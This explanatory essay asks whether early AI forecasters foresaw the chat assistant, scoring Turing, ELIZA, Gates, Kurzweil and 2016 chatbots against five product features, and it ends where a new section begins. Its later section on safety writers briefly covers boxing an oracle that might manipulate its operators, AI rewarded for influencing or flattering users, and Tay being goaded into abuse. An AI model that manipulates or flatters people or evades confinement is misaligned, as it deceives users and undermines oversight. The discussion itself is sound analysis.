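# Did early AI forecasters foresee the chat assistant, or only how capable AI would become?

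## What would count as having foreseen the chat assistant?

A chat assistant is a general language model that its developers have trained to play one helpful speaker in an open-ended conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Willison (2025) recalled that a million people signed up in the first five days. By September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

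People had been forecasting AI for decades before ChatGPT. Most of them wrote about what machines would be able to do, and when. Fewer tried to describe the product, including what a user would see, how developers would train it, and who would get access. The difference matters to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers pick their problems years before the systems arrive. Researchers working on prosaic alignment, for example, assume that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods. Whether anybody foresaw ChatGPT depends a lot on the standard, since a loose one would include everyone who ever imagined a talking computer.

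### One request, handled four ways

Suppose someone types "write a polite refusal to this invitation" and pastes the invitation underneath.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, a base model from 2020, learned to predict the next word across a large collection of internet text. Given a request for a letter, a base model continues the page. If pages that start this way are usually lists of writing exercises, it will probably add another exercise ("write a thank-you note for this gift"). The same post shows GPT-3 responding to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a string of similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model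 was guessing at a pattern, as if the words came from a random webpage. A skilled user could still get the letter by typing "Dear Anna, thank you so much for asking me, but" and letting the model finish.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model carry out a request instead of continuing the text. If asked for a letter declining an invitation, an instruction-tuned model writes a short one and stops. Developers often do part of this training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, such as a curt letter and a gracious one, and the training moves the model toward outputs that people rate higher.

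A chat assistant can continue the conversation after it drafts the letter. The user can reply "warmer, and leave out the part about the dog", and the assistant revises its draft. It keeps the same courteous manner whether the next question is about etiquette or tax. If the user asks for a letter that threatens the host, the assistant may decline to write it.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as browsing or running code. It could find the invitation in the user's mailbox without needing the pasted text, check the calendar, draft the letter and send it, perhaps after asking for approval. Programmers sometimes get this behaviour from a scaffold, a program that links several model calls and tools, so that one call drafts the letter and another checks it. By contrast, writers on AI safety used the terms "tool AI" and "oracle" for imagined systems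 that only compute or answer, and leave all action to people.

### Four things a forecast can be about

A capability forecast is a prediction of what tasks AI will be able to do, how well and by when. An example is "By 2023 a program will write letters of refusal that readers think a person wrote." Form covers a product's interface, the behaviour its makers train it for, and whether it answers questions or takes actions. Someone who predicted that the letter would come from a courteous assistant in a chat window was forecasting form. Deployment mode means who gets access and how. A developer can keep a model for internal use, sell other programmers a connection to it, open a public website, or publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download. Adoption is how many people use a product and what they pay for it.

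These four can change separately, and around 2022 they did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its instruction-tuned models, argues mainly that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following a user's intent. OpenAI's raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train the base model, and OpenAI thought of it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. A forecaster who tracked only model size would have found nothing remarkable in a 1.3-billion-weight model, although using it was very different. Much of ChatGPT's capability also existed for months before the public saw it in this form. Its underlying model came from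 a series that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022).

Capability and form overlap in places. Developers decide that an assistant should turn down some requests, so refusal is part of its form. But refusing reliably is also a capability, and in January 2022 OpenAI still described it as an open research problem. A forecast about something like refusal could reasonably count as either.

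### What shipped, 2020 to 2026

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a developer interface to GPT-3, which let other companies' software send the model text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) called this "text in, text out" interface general-purpose, whereas most AI systems then had one use each. Developers had to apply for access, which was limited to a private beta. OpenAI gave three reasons for hosting the model instead of publishing it: the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. It also reviewed each customer's product before launch. It considered open-ended products especially prone to misuse, meaning those that let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as a public chat assistant does.

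Instruction-following models became the default on the developer interface on 27 January 2022, after more than a year in beta, so the end of 2021 is a convenient cut-off for early forecasts. Forecasts from the next eleven months are still useful, but they need a label because their authors could already try a model that followed instructions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after some hesitation inside the company. It described ChatGPT as a sibling of the January models and said the dialogue format let it answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests. ChatGPT was free to use during what the company called a research preview.

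Chat assistants gained the ability to act in stages. During 2023 ChatGPT became able to browse the web and run code, and in October 2024 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic offered developers a model that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. According to MacRumors (2025), paying users could choose "agent mode" from a menu and then switch between conversation and action within one chat, with a limit of 40 messages a month on most plans and 400 on the most expensive. OpenAI released another agent, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* listed it as available on every plan in the desktop app.

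The newest step is Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents". A dot takes on an ongoing responsibility and works without a new request each time. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them use, and that Meta and a startup called Instinct sell competing products. At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could have a dot. Asked about the limit in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the computing cost and the value of watching how a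 smaller group used the feature. OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan on 2 December 2026.

Chat still has far more users than AI systems that act for people. At the end of September, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) relayed OpenAI's figures of over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex together, about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. The true share of people who let an AI system act for them may be higher, because the count came too early to include Dots and probably misses a good deal of tool use inside ordinary chats. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, drawing on Bloomberg, cites OpenAI's own figures that over 100 million ChatGPT users now pay.

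### Five features of the product

The chat assistant can be divided into five features. A forecaster could have foreseen any one of them without the others, so a single hit-or-miss score would be too coarse.

- Free conversation: the user writes or speaks ordinary language, with no commands or menus to learn, and can follow up.
- One general model: the same system drafts letters, explains physics and repairs code, where many people might have expected a separate program for each.
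- A trained persona: the developer has shaped the model into a consistent, helpful character that can refuse.
- Open hosted access: the developer runs the model on its own machines and lets anyone use it.
- Action: the system can operate a computer for the user as well as answer.

OpenAI's releases acquired these at different times.

| Release | Free conversation | One general model | Trained persona | Open hosted access | Action |
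|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | no | yes | no | hosted, by application | no |
| Instruction-following models, January 2022 | single requests | yes | helpful, but refusal unreliable | hosted, for developers | no |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | yes | yes | yes | paying users | yes |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | every plan, on desktop | yes |
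| Dots, September 2026 | yes | yes | yes | paying users | yes |

Dates therefore need checking separately for each part of a forecast. A writer who in 2020 promised a general assistant that books flights "within three years" was right about when the general model would arrive but expected the booking too soon.

### Scoring a forecast

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes working with the consultancy Arb Research to find out how well past futurists had done. Arb gathered the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, pulled out every prediction it could find, and rated each one twice.

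A prediction's correctness is rated 0 if it is unambiguously wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is unambiguously right. Its difficulty is rated from 1 to 5: 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if it was prescient, with no trend to go on. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score between 0 and 10. Asimov averaged 2.5, but he was typically looking more than thirty years ahead, so his score is a poor comparison for someone writing in 2020 about 2023.

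Suppose a forecaster had written in 2019, "By 2025 anyone will be able to ask a computer for a letter and get a good one back, and each trade will have its own program for this, trained on that trade's papers." The part about letters came true. The part about separate programs mostly did not, since a plumber and a solicitor can now use the same general model. As a whole, the prediction is a near miss, so it gets 1 for correctness. Programs that generated text were already improving in 2019 and specialised software was the norm, which suggests a difficulty of 3. The score is therefore 1 × 3 = 3. If a scorer splits the prediction in two, the part about letters gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the part about trades gets 0. The average is still 3, but the split record is far more useful because we can see from it that the forecaster was right about the letters and missed the single general model.

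The scale gives every outright miss a 0, however far off the prediction was. The scores also don't reflect confidence, because Karnofsky chose not to have Arb record how sure the writers had been.

Hindsight is a bigger worry, because the scorer rates difficulty after the event, when the outcome already seems natural. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Arb first gave this a difficulty of at least 4 and later lowered it to 3. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of the Clarke predictions that had kept a 4. The change takes at least two points off the score, though the prediction itself was the same. A chat window looks obvious in 2026, so a fair test would judge a forecast of it against what informed people thought likely when the forecaster wrote.

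Vague wording is another problem, because a sentence that is vague enough will fit whatever happens. A forecast deserves credit for a feature only if its wording would have ruled something out. Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's scorer counted autopilots as close enough and marked the forecast correct. A reader then objected that Heinlein had meant one central system, and Arb agreed to call it ambiguous. "People will talk to their computers" is also too vague, since it fits both ChatGPT and a telephone menu with speech recognition.

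People also tend to remember only the forecasters who were right. Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing three writers famous for their fiction and counting only predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and recorded the failures as well as the successes. Of Asimov's long-range predictions, 23 were right, 29 were wrong and 14 were unclear. Of Heinlein's difficult ones, one came true and 16 failed, so anyone who quoted only the success could make him look prescient. The selection may still favour the group slightly, if readers kept admiring these three partly because their imagined futures aged well. A search for early descriptions of the chat assistant carries the same risk, because it will find the people who described one and miss those who were confidently describing something else in the same years.

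## Who predicted a computer you could talk to, and how did they think it would work?

Many people did, starting at least as early as 1950 with the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and has to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing expected that in about fifty years, a computer with room for roughly a billion binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

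Turing's date of 2000 was too early, but he was right about two of the five features. Users would type ordinary language, and a single machine would handle almost any subject. In his sample questions, the same player has to deal with poetry, arithmetic and chess.

Turing imagined a machine with a different character from ChatGPT's. When asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player in his example declines because it "never could write poetry". When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for half a minute and gives an answer that is 100 too low. These responses help it pass for human, which is the aim of the game, but an assistant should write the sonnet and get the sum right.

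Turing also estimated how long it might take to write the program by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the number he thought necessary. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested programming a simple "child machine" and then educating it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done and a punishment would make it less likely, which is also the idea behind RLHF.

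Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach a machine very little, because each one carries so little information. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and gets a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore thought the machine would need another channel of communication, and suggested orders in a symbolic language or English lessons in which a teacher points at things and names them. Today's assistants learn most of what they know from a huge quantity of text before developers train them with rewards. Turing did mention one large text, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but only to illustrate how much memory two billion digits was.

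By 1966 people could hold a conversation of sorts with a real program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described software at MIT that people used through a typewriter linked to a shared computer. The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep whatever word came between "you" and "me" and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

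Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person. Jerz quotes a story from Richard Wallace, who built a later chatbot, in which Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read her conversations with the program. It was therefore fairly clear by the mid-1960s that people wanted to talk to a computer, even if it understood nothing.

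Weizenbaum saw firm limits to ELIZA's method. He thought a better program would start with a store of facts about the world and reveal what it failed to understand, whereas ELIZA hid it. It would also build a picture of the user. If a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program might infer that he was widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum hoped such a program would talk to many people and learn something from each. This is fairly close to learning from text, although he pictured the conversations as adding to knowledge the program already had.

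### An assistant that knows its owner

In the 1980s and 1990s, people began to imagine the talking computer as a personal assistant. The usual example is *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute film that Apple made for a conference speech in 1987. In it, a professor talks to Phil, an on-screen agent in a bow tie, who helps with research and the calendar. Willison (2024) remarked in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* that recent AI demonstrations had come close to it. Based on the film alone, one could credit Apple with foreseeing a general assistant that converses freely, has a persona and takes actions, 35 years before ChatGPT.

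The film's makers gave accounts that make that hard to defend. Dubberly Design Office (2007), the studio of the film's creative director, Hugh Dubberly, explained that Phil talks because the audience would otherwise have watched a silent professor pointing at a screen. The team had about six weeks and $60,000, and expected viewers to recognise a conversing computer as science fiction. Bud Colligan, who paid for the film from Apple's education marketing budget, wrote in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator Video Came About* that it had nothing to do with the company's product strategy. Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, matched Phil to Siri and ChatGPT, but denied that the film was significant for its technology forecast. The idea did not look obviously right to later viewers either. Gizmodo's *Apple's Knowledge Navigator (1987)* called the friendly conversation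 the film's most "paleo-futuristic" aspect and wondered about its inefficiency.

Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, made a forecast in *The Road Ahead* (1995), which Elon University quotes in its database of old predictions. He wrote that exchanges with computers would eventually become "quite conversational", that a computer would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence within ten years, and that users would have a personal agent with a personality. In another passage in the database, he explained that the agent would become useful by remembering what its owner had done before and looking for patterns, as a new human assistant does. He wrote that you can't tell an assistant on the first day to send a copy to everybody who should know about something, but after some months you can. Gates called this "softer software".

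Gates and most of the other writers of the 1990s assumed that software would become helpful by learning about one person. In 2022, ChatGPT could draft a letter for a stranger within seconds, even though it had no information about the stranger's colleagues.

Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, liked to compare a computer you could talk to with a well-trained English butler, who answers the phone, recognises the caller and may tell a white lie for his employer. He wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that such an agent has to know about some field and about its user's tastes and acquaintances in that field. He rejected the idea of one central, all-knowing agent. In an extract quoted by Elon University, he said it was much more likely that people would have a collection of programs, each "pretty good at one thing" and very good at communicating with the others. That prediction was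 wrong for chat assistants, which use a single general model.

Pattie Maes was building agents of this kind at the Media Lab. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) publicly debated whether users should delegate tasks to software or control it directly. One of Maes's agents, Letizia, tracked what its user read on the web and searched ahead through the links for pages on the same subjects. Another system, Kasbah, let people delegate small sales. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. Maes therefore foresaw software that acts for its user, even while the user does something else, but most of the agents she described didn't use natural language.

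Her opponent, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, argued strongly against conversational interfaces. Several companies had sold programs that answered typed English questions about databases and spreadsheets, but those products were gone. Microsoft Bob, which gave the computer a playful "social interface", had also failed. He argued that speaking takes up short-term memory that users need for their task, while pointing by hand leaves more of it free. He also worried that users would be unable to predict what a humanlike agent would do and would feel less responsible for the result. He wanted to show thousands of items on the screen at once and give users sliders to filter them. As far as he could see, a humanlike or social interface was not the future of computing.

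Shneiderman's forecast was better than Gates's for about the next twenty years. But he was judging conversation by products that understood very little, so their failure reflected the state of the technology as much as the interface. Gates drew the opposite lesson from Bob. He told researchers that Microsoft had been "just a bit ahead of our time", according to Computerworld's *Bill Gates vows return of Microsoft Bob*. In 2023 he wrote that the agents in his 1995 book had only recently become practical, according to VentureBeat's *As Bill Gates invests in personal AI*. Some of Shneiderman's objections still apply now that the technology works, especially his objection about responsibility.

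### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on his predictions, so others could check them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 people would interact with computers mostly through gestures and two-way spoken language (quoted in the blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019*, 2019). He also predicted that by then people would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities, such as companions and teachers, and that an ordinary computer would have about as much computing power as a human brain.

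Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as true or nearly true. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that outside graders found the 2009 predictions split about evenly between right and wrong, and that those for 2019 did considerably worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the organiser divided the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and 34 volunteers returned ratings. More than half of the statements were rated strongly wrong.

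The sentence about spoken language also looks wrong if "most" is taken literally, since people in 2019 mainly typed and tapped, though a generous grader might count swiping a phone as a gesture. The line about automated personalities is much easier to satisfy, because a few people using a chatbot for company would be enough. Graders have to decide whether "X is Y" means that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once, a problem raised in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the earlier grading.

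Kurzweil did expect machines to learn from text. In the same book, he forecast that by 2029 computers would have read all available human literature and could learn without people feeding them knowledge. But he placed this a decade after spoken conversation had become the normal way to use a computer. Developers instead trained computers on text first, and that training made conversation work.

### The bots of 2016

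In March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented "conversation as a platform" at the company's developer conference, and Microsoft released tools for building chatbots. Facebook opened Messenger to bots in April, and Mark Zuckerberg demonstrated how to order flowers by sending a message. Customers would message a business as they would a friend, instead of using a separate app for every shop and airline. By the autumn developers had put more than 30,000 bots on Messenger.

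Most of these bots sorted messages into a list of requests. A developer wrote the list, with entries such as "order flowers" or "track a delivery", and supplied example sentences for each. Software then matched a message to one of the requests and picked out the details it needed. A bot could take the product, recipient and date from "Send tulips to my sister on Friday", fill in an order and follow a script from there. If a message fitted nothing on the list, such as "What would cheer up someone whose dog has just died?", the bot would apologise or offer a menu.

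The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2017 that Facebook's bots failed on about 70% of requests unless a person stepped in. Many bots resorted to buttons, which made them a slower version of the app or website they were supposed to replace. Facebook's own assistant, M, could do more because human contractors handled much of the work. That was too expensive to offer to everyone, and Facebook closed M in January 2018.

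Microsoft also released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, that March. Tay was meant to learn from the people who talked to it, much as Weizenbaum had hoped a program would fifty years earlier. But it hadn't been given a character robust enough to resist its users, who soon had it posting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

The companies got two of the five features right: people would chat freely, and they would do it with software that a company hosted and opened to the public. They also expected the bots to take orders and bookings. But they planned a separate bot for each business, whereas ChatGPT would be one model for nearly everything, and their method could not make even those narrow bots work very well. In 2018, a forecaster who had watched the bots fail could reasonably have concluded that people didn't want to chat with computers.

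### Two books from the last years before ChatGPT

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, expected better personal assistants to follow events in the user's life through messages and calendars, and to help with matters such as health, education and money. Assistants at the time relied heavily on prepared responses and understood little.

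He thought a machine that could really read would be enormously valuable, and wrote that it would get through everything humans have ever written by lunchtime. But he counted language understanding among the conceptual breakthroughs still to come, partly because of a circular problem: reading takes knowledge, and people get much of their knowledge from reading. OpenAI had already found a way around this problem. Its 2019 model GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, picked up some knowledge by learning to predict the next word. Few people at the time could tell how far this approach would go.

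The second book, *AI 2041* (September 2021), came out after GPT-3. It alternates stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with essays by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. In one story, "Twin Sparrows", orphaned twins in Korea each grow up with an AI companion that adapts to its child. This is again an assistant that knows its owner. In the accompanying essay, Lee explained how GPT-3 learns from text and imagined a distant successor, "GPT-23", that had taken in every written word and every video. People would only have to ask it the right questions.

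Lee was right about the mechanism, and he expected one general model. His prediction probably rates 3 out of 5 for difficulty on Arb's scale, since developers could already use GPT-3 and Google had announced its chatbots Meena and LaMDA. His timeline was too long. He allowed twenty years for an all-knowing system, and the public was using a much more modest one within fifteen months.

### What they put behind the interface

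The table compares all ten with the five features. A dash means the author left the feature out or was too vague to score.

| Source | Free conversation | One general model | Persona | Open hosted access | Action | Where the ability would come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | yes | yes | imitates a human | – | – | programming by hand, or a teacher |
| Weizenbaum's plans, 1966 | yes | – | admits ignorance | – | – | stored facts, a model of the user, many conversations |
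| *Knowledge Navigator*, 1987 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | no explanation |
| Gates, 1995 | yes | – | yes | – | yes | one user's past activity |
| Negroponte, 1995 | yes | no | yes | – | yes | knowledge of one field and one user |
| Maes, 1997 | no | no | no | – | yes | one user's habits |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | yes | – | yes | – | – | computing power, with mass reading by 2029 |
| Bot platforms, 2016 | yes | no | – | yes | yes | lists of requests and scripts |
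| Russell, 2019 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | reading, after further breakthroughs |
| Lee and Chen, 2021 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | one model trained on text |

Nine of the ten expected free conversation. Only Lee attributed it to a general model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and he already had an example to look at. These are famous cases, so the proportions are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, a reader who collected such predictions in 2015 would have learned that people would talk to computers, but almost nothing about how developers would make that possible.

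The missing mechanism matters because how an assistant gets its knowledge determines much of the product. If engineers have to enter knowledge by hand, they will cover one trade at a time and tend to build a separate bot for each business. If an assistant learns mainly from its owner, it will start out nearly useless and improve over months, and no two people will have the same one. A model trained on text can be useful to anyone on most subjects from the first day, so a company can put a single model on a public website.

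Some of these writers imagined computers working through large amounts of text. In a 1994 article quoted by Elon University, Negroponte described an agent that reads every newspaper and writes a summary for one person. According to Elon University, Gates expected the text of millions of books to go online and thought readers would be able to ask it questions. In both accounts, the software would already understand language before it searched or condensed the text.

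## What form did AI safety researchers expect AI to take?

Most AI safety researchers pictured a system that pursues goals, and few said much about what using it would be like. They wanted to know what an advanced AI would try to do and whether anybody could stop it, while companies such as Apple and Microsoft had been asking how people would talk to computers. The researchers usually wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, so the ChatGPT of 2022 was much less capable than the AI they had in mind.

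Some of these authors were forecasting. Others listed designs that somebody might build and worked out how each could fail. Such an analysis isn't wrong just because nobody built the design, so it would be unfair to mark it the way graders marked Kurzweil's predictions. But it is fair to ask whether any of the listed designs covered the chat assistant.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The best-known list of possible forms is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who called his four types "castes". According to *Superintelligence 15*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be very long-term. The fourth caste, the tool, is software that doesn't pursue goals. People who proposed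 tools had in mind something like a flight control system or a virtual assistant, but more flexible and capable.

In the invitation example, an oracle would write the refusal and leave the user to send it, while a genie would send it. A sovereign managing someone's social life might decline the invitation before that person had read it. A tool could write the same refusal as an oracle, so a user might not be able to tell them apart, but they would differ in whether anything inside the software was pursuing a goal.

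Bostrom was mainly interested in the precautions that each caste allows. Operators can "box" an oracle by limiting its contact with the world to text. They can also give it a fairly simple goal, such as answering truthfully using only a stored snapshot of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. An oracle with the goal of scoring well across many questions might steer people toward easy ones, so Bostrom suggested resetting it after each answer.

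The limits Bostrom proposed resemble how chat assistants work. Language models learn from a stored copy of much of the internet, and by default a new conversation starts from the same weights as the last one. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Bostrom proposed these limits to restrain a superintelligence that might manipulate people, whereas ChatGPT worked this way because of how its developers trained and ran it.

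He came closer to predicting the assistant's character. He thought that building an AI that could answer any question in ordinary language would be as hard as building general AI, and that developers who managed it could probably also make an AI that understood people's intentions fairly well. He considered an oracle that would refuse to answer if it predicted that its answer would lead to a catastrophe. He thought a good genie would follow the spirit of a command and behave like a "super-butler". It might also describe the likely results and ask for confirmation before acting, much as a dot now asks before requesting a refund.

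Bostrom's oracle differs most from the chat assistants that shipped in who could use it. He expected an oracle to give enormous power to whoever ran it, and he worried that its answers could be dangerous even to the operator. He therefore wanted a careful protocol for who asks which questions, in what order, and who hears the answers. The chat assistant is instead available on a public website with over a billion users.

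None of this was a prediction that developers would build oracles. Bostrom concluded that finding the safest type of AI would take more research. He thought a sovereign might be safer in one respect, because nobody could use it for private ends once it was running. He also pointed out that one type can imitate another. An oracle, for example, can give step-by-step instructions for a job or write the source code of a genie. Programmers later turned chat models into agents in much the same way, by running the commands and code that the models wrote.

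The reading group's notes sort the castes on two scales: how strongly an AI pursues goals, and how much control people keep while it works. These scales are more useful than the four caste names for describing real products. ChatGPT in 2022 left people nearly all the control because it stopped after each reply, while a dot that watches prices for weeks leaves them less. According to the notes, an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, and an AI could be too slow to compete if a person had to understand its every decision.

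### The argument over tool AI

The idea of AI as a tool entered the debate in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book. Holden Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals in harmony with human ones, and it called such an AI "Friendly".

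In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent. By this he meant a program that acts to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anybody.

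He described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool explains A to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which of the two to build.

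Karnofsky predicted that AI would take the form of a tool, as well as recommending it. He wrote that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that software was constantly becoming better than people in new areas. For example, Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

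He insisted that his tool was different from an oracle. Existing discussions described an oracle as either a dangerous agent confined in a box or an agent carefully designed to have the goal of answering questions. His tool had no goals, so it didn't need to be confined.

Another passage in the same essay fits chat assistants better than the tool does. Karnofsky wrote that programmers could evaluate Siri's intelligence only by how helpful it was to people. AI might therefore gradually acquire "friendliness" as developers tried to make it useful. RLHF works a little like this, since the same ratings can teach a model both to be useful and to behave well.

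Yudkowsky replied within a few months, objecting mainly to the seemingly harmless step in which the tool explains its plan. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, advised you to move a pawn, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. An AI might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer cure when no human could check that the resulting protein would fold as promised. If the designers responded by scoring plans on how well the user understands or likes them, they would be rewarding the program for influencing the user.

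Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculation was as simple as it looked. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A program that planned across all subjects would have to find shortcuts, and for a hard enough problem it would have to do original research and write new software. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed about thirty years and specially written programs to show that twenty moves are always enough to solve it. He concluded that designing a safe tool would take much the same skills as designing a safe agent.

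Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky, in considering what people would build by default, had noticed only the software that users see. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking anyone, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Whether software asks a person first depends on whether the person's input is worth the delay, and Yudkowsky thought it usually wasn't. He added that AI programmers were generally keener on self-driving cars than on better maps. He said that tools were far from an obvious solution, and named several pioneers of AI who had never proposed them, but he did not call tools impossible or even a bad idea.

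Karnofsky's default was the better guide to the first general AI that reached the mass market, because ChatGPT wrote text and left any action to people. But its software differed greatly from his sketch. His tool scores plans by a parameter that its programmers chose and can show its reasoning, whereas a language model scores possible next pieces of text, and its developers cannot tell from the weights why it recommended one letter over another. Yudkowsky's worry about explanations has therefore held up well. So has his worry about influence, since training on people's ratings can reward a model for flattering them.

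In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that people could build tool AIs but predicted that agents would outcompete them.

One reason is economic. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision in a trading firm, better software can at most double the speed. If the supervisor takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. People also want the result more than the advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it.

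The other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. Gwern listed choices that a learning system can make, such as which examples to study, how long to think about a hard one, and when to consult a database or the internet. A system that makes these choices well will learn more than one that passively receives data. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but it had to play against itself to rise from professional to superhuman level. An agent can also always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

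*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the economic point, attributing the laboratories' work on agents to business sense and user demand. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should use the most effective resources available, which include the AI itself.

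Gwern was clearly making a forecast, but gave no date and allowed for exceptions where agents were considerably worse or where law and fear slowed them down, so chat coming first doesn't refute it. The argument about intelligence held up less well in the short run, because ChatGPT got most of its ability passively, by predicting a fixed collection of text. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern wrote that the danger of agent-like behaviour arising inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents.

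### Many services instead of one agent

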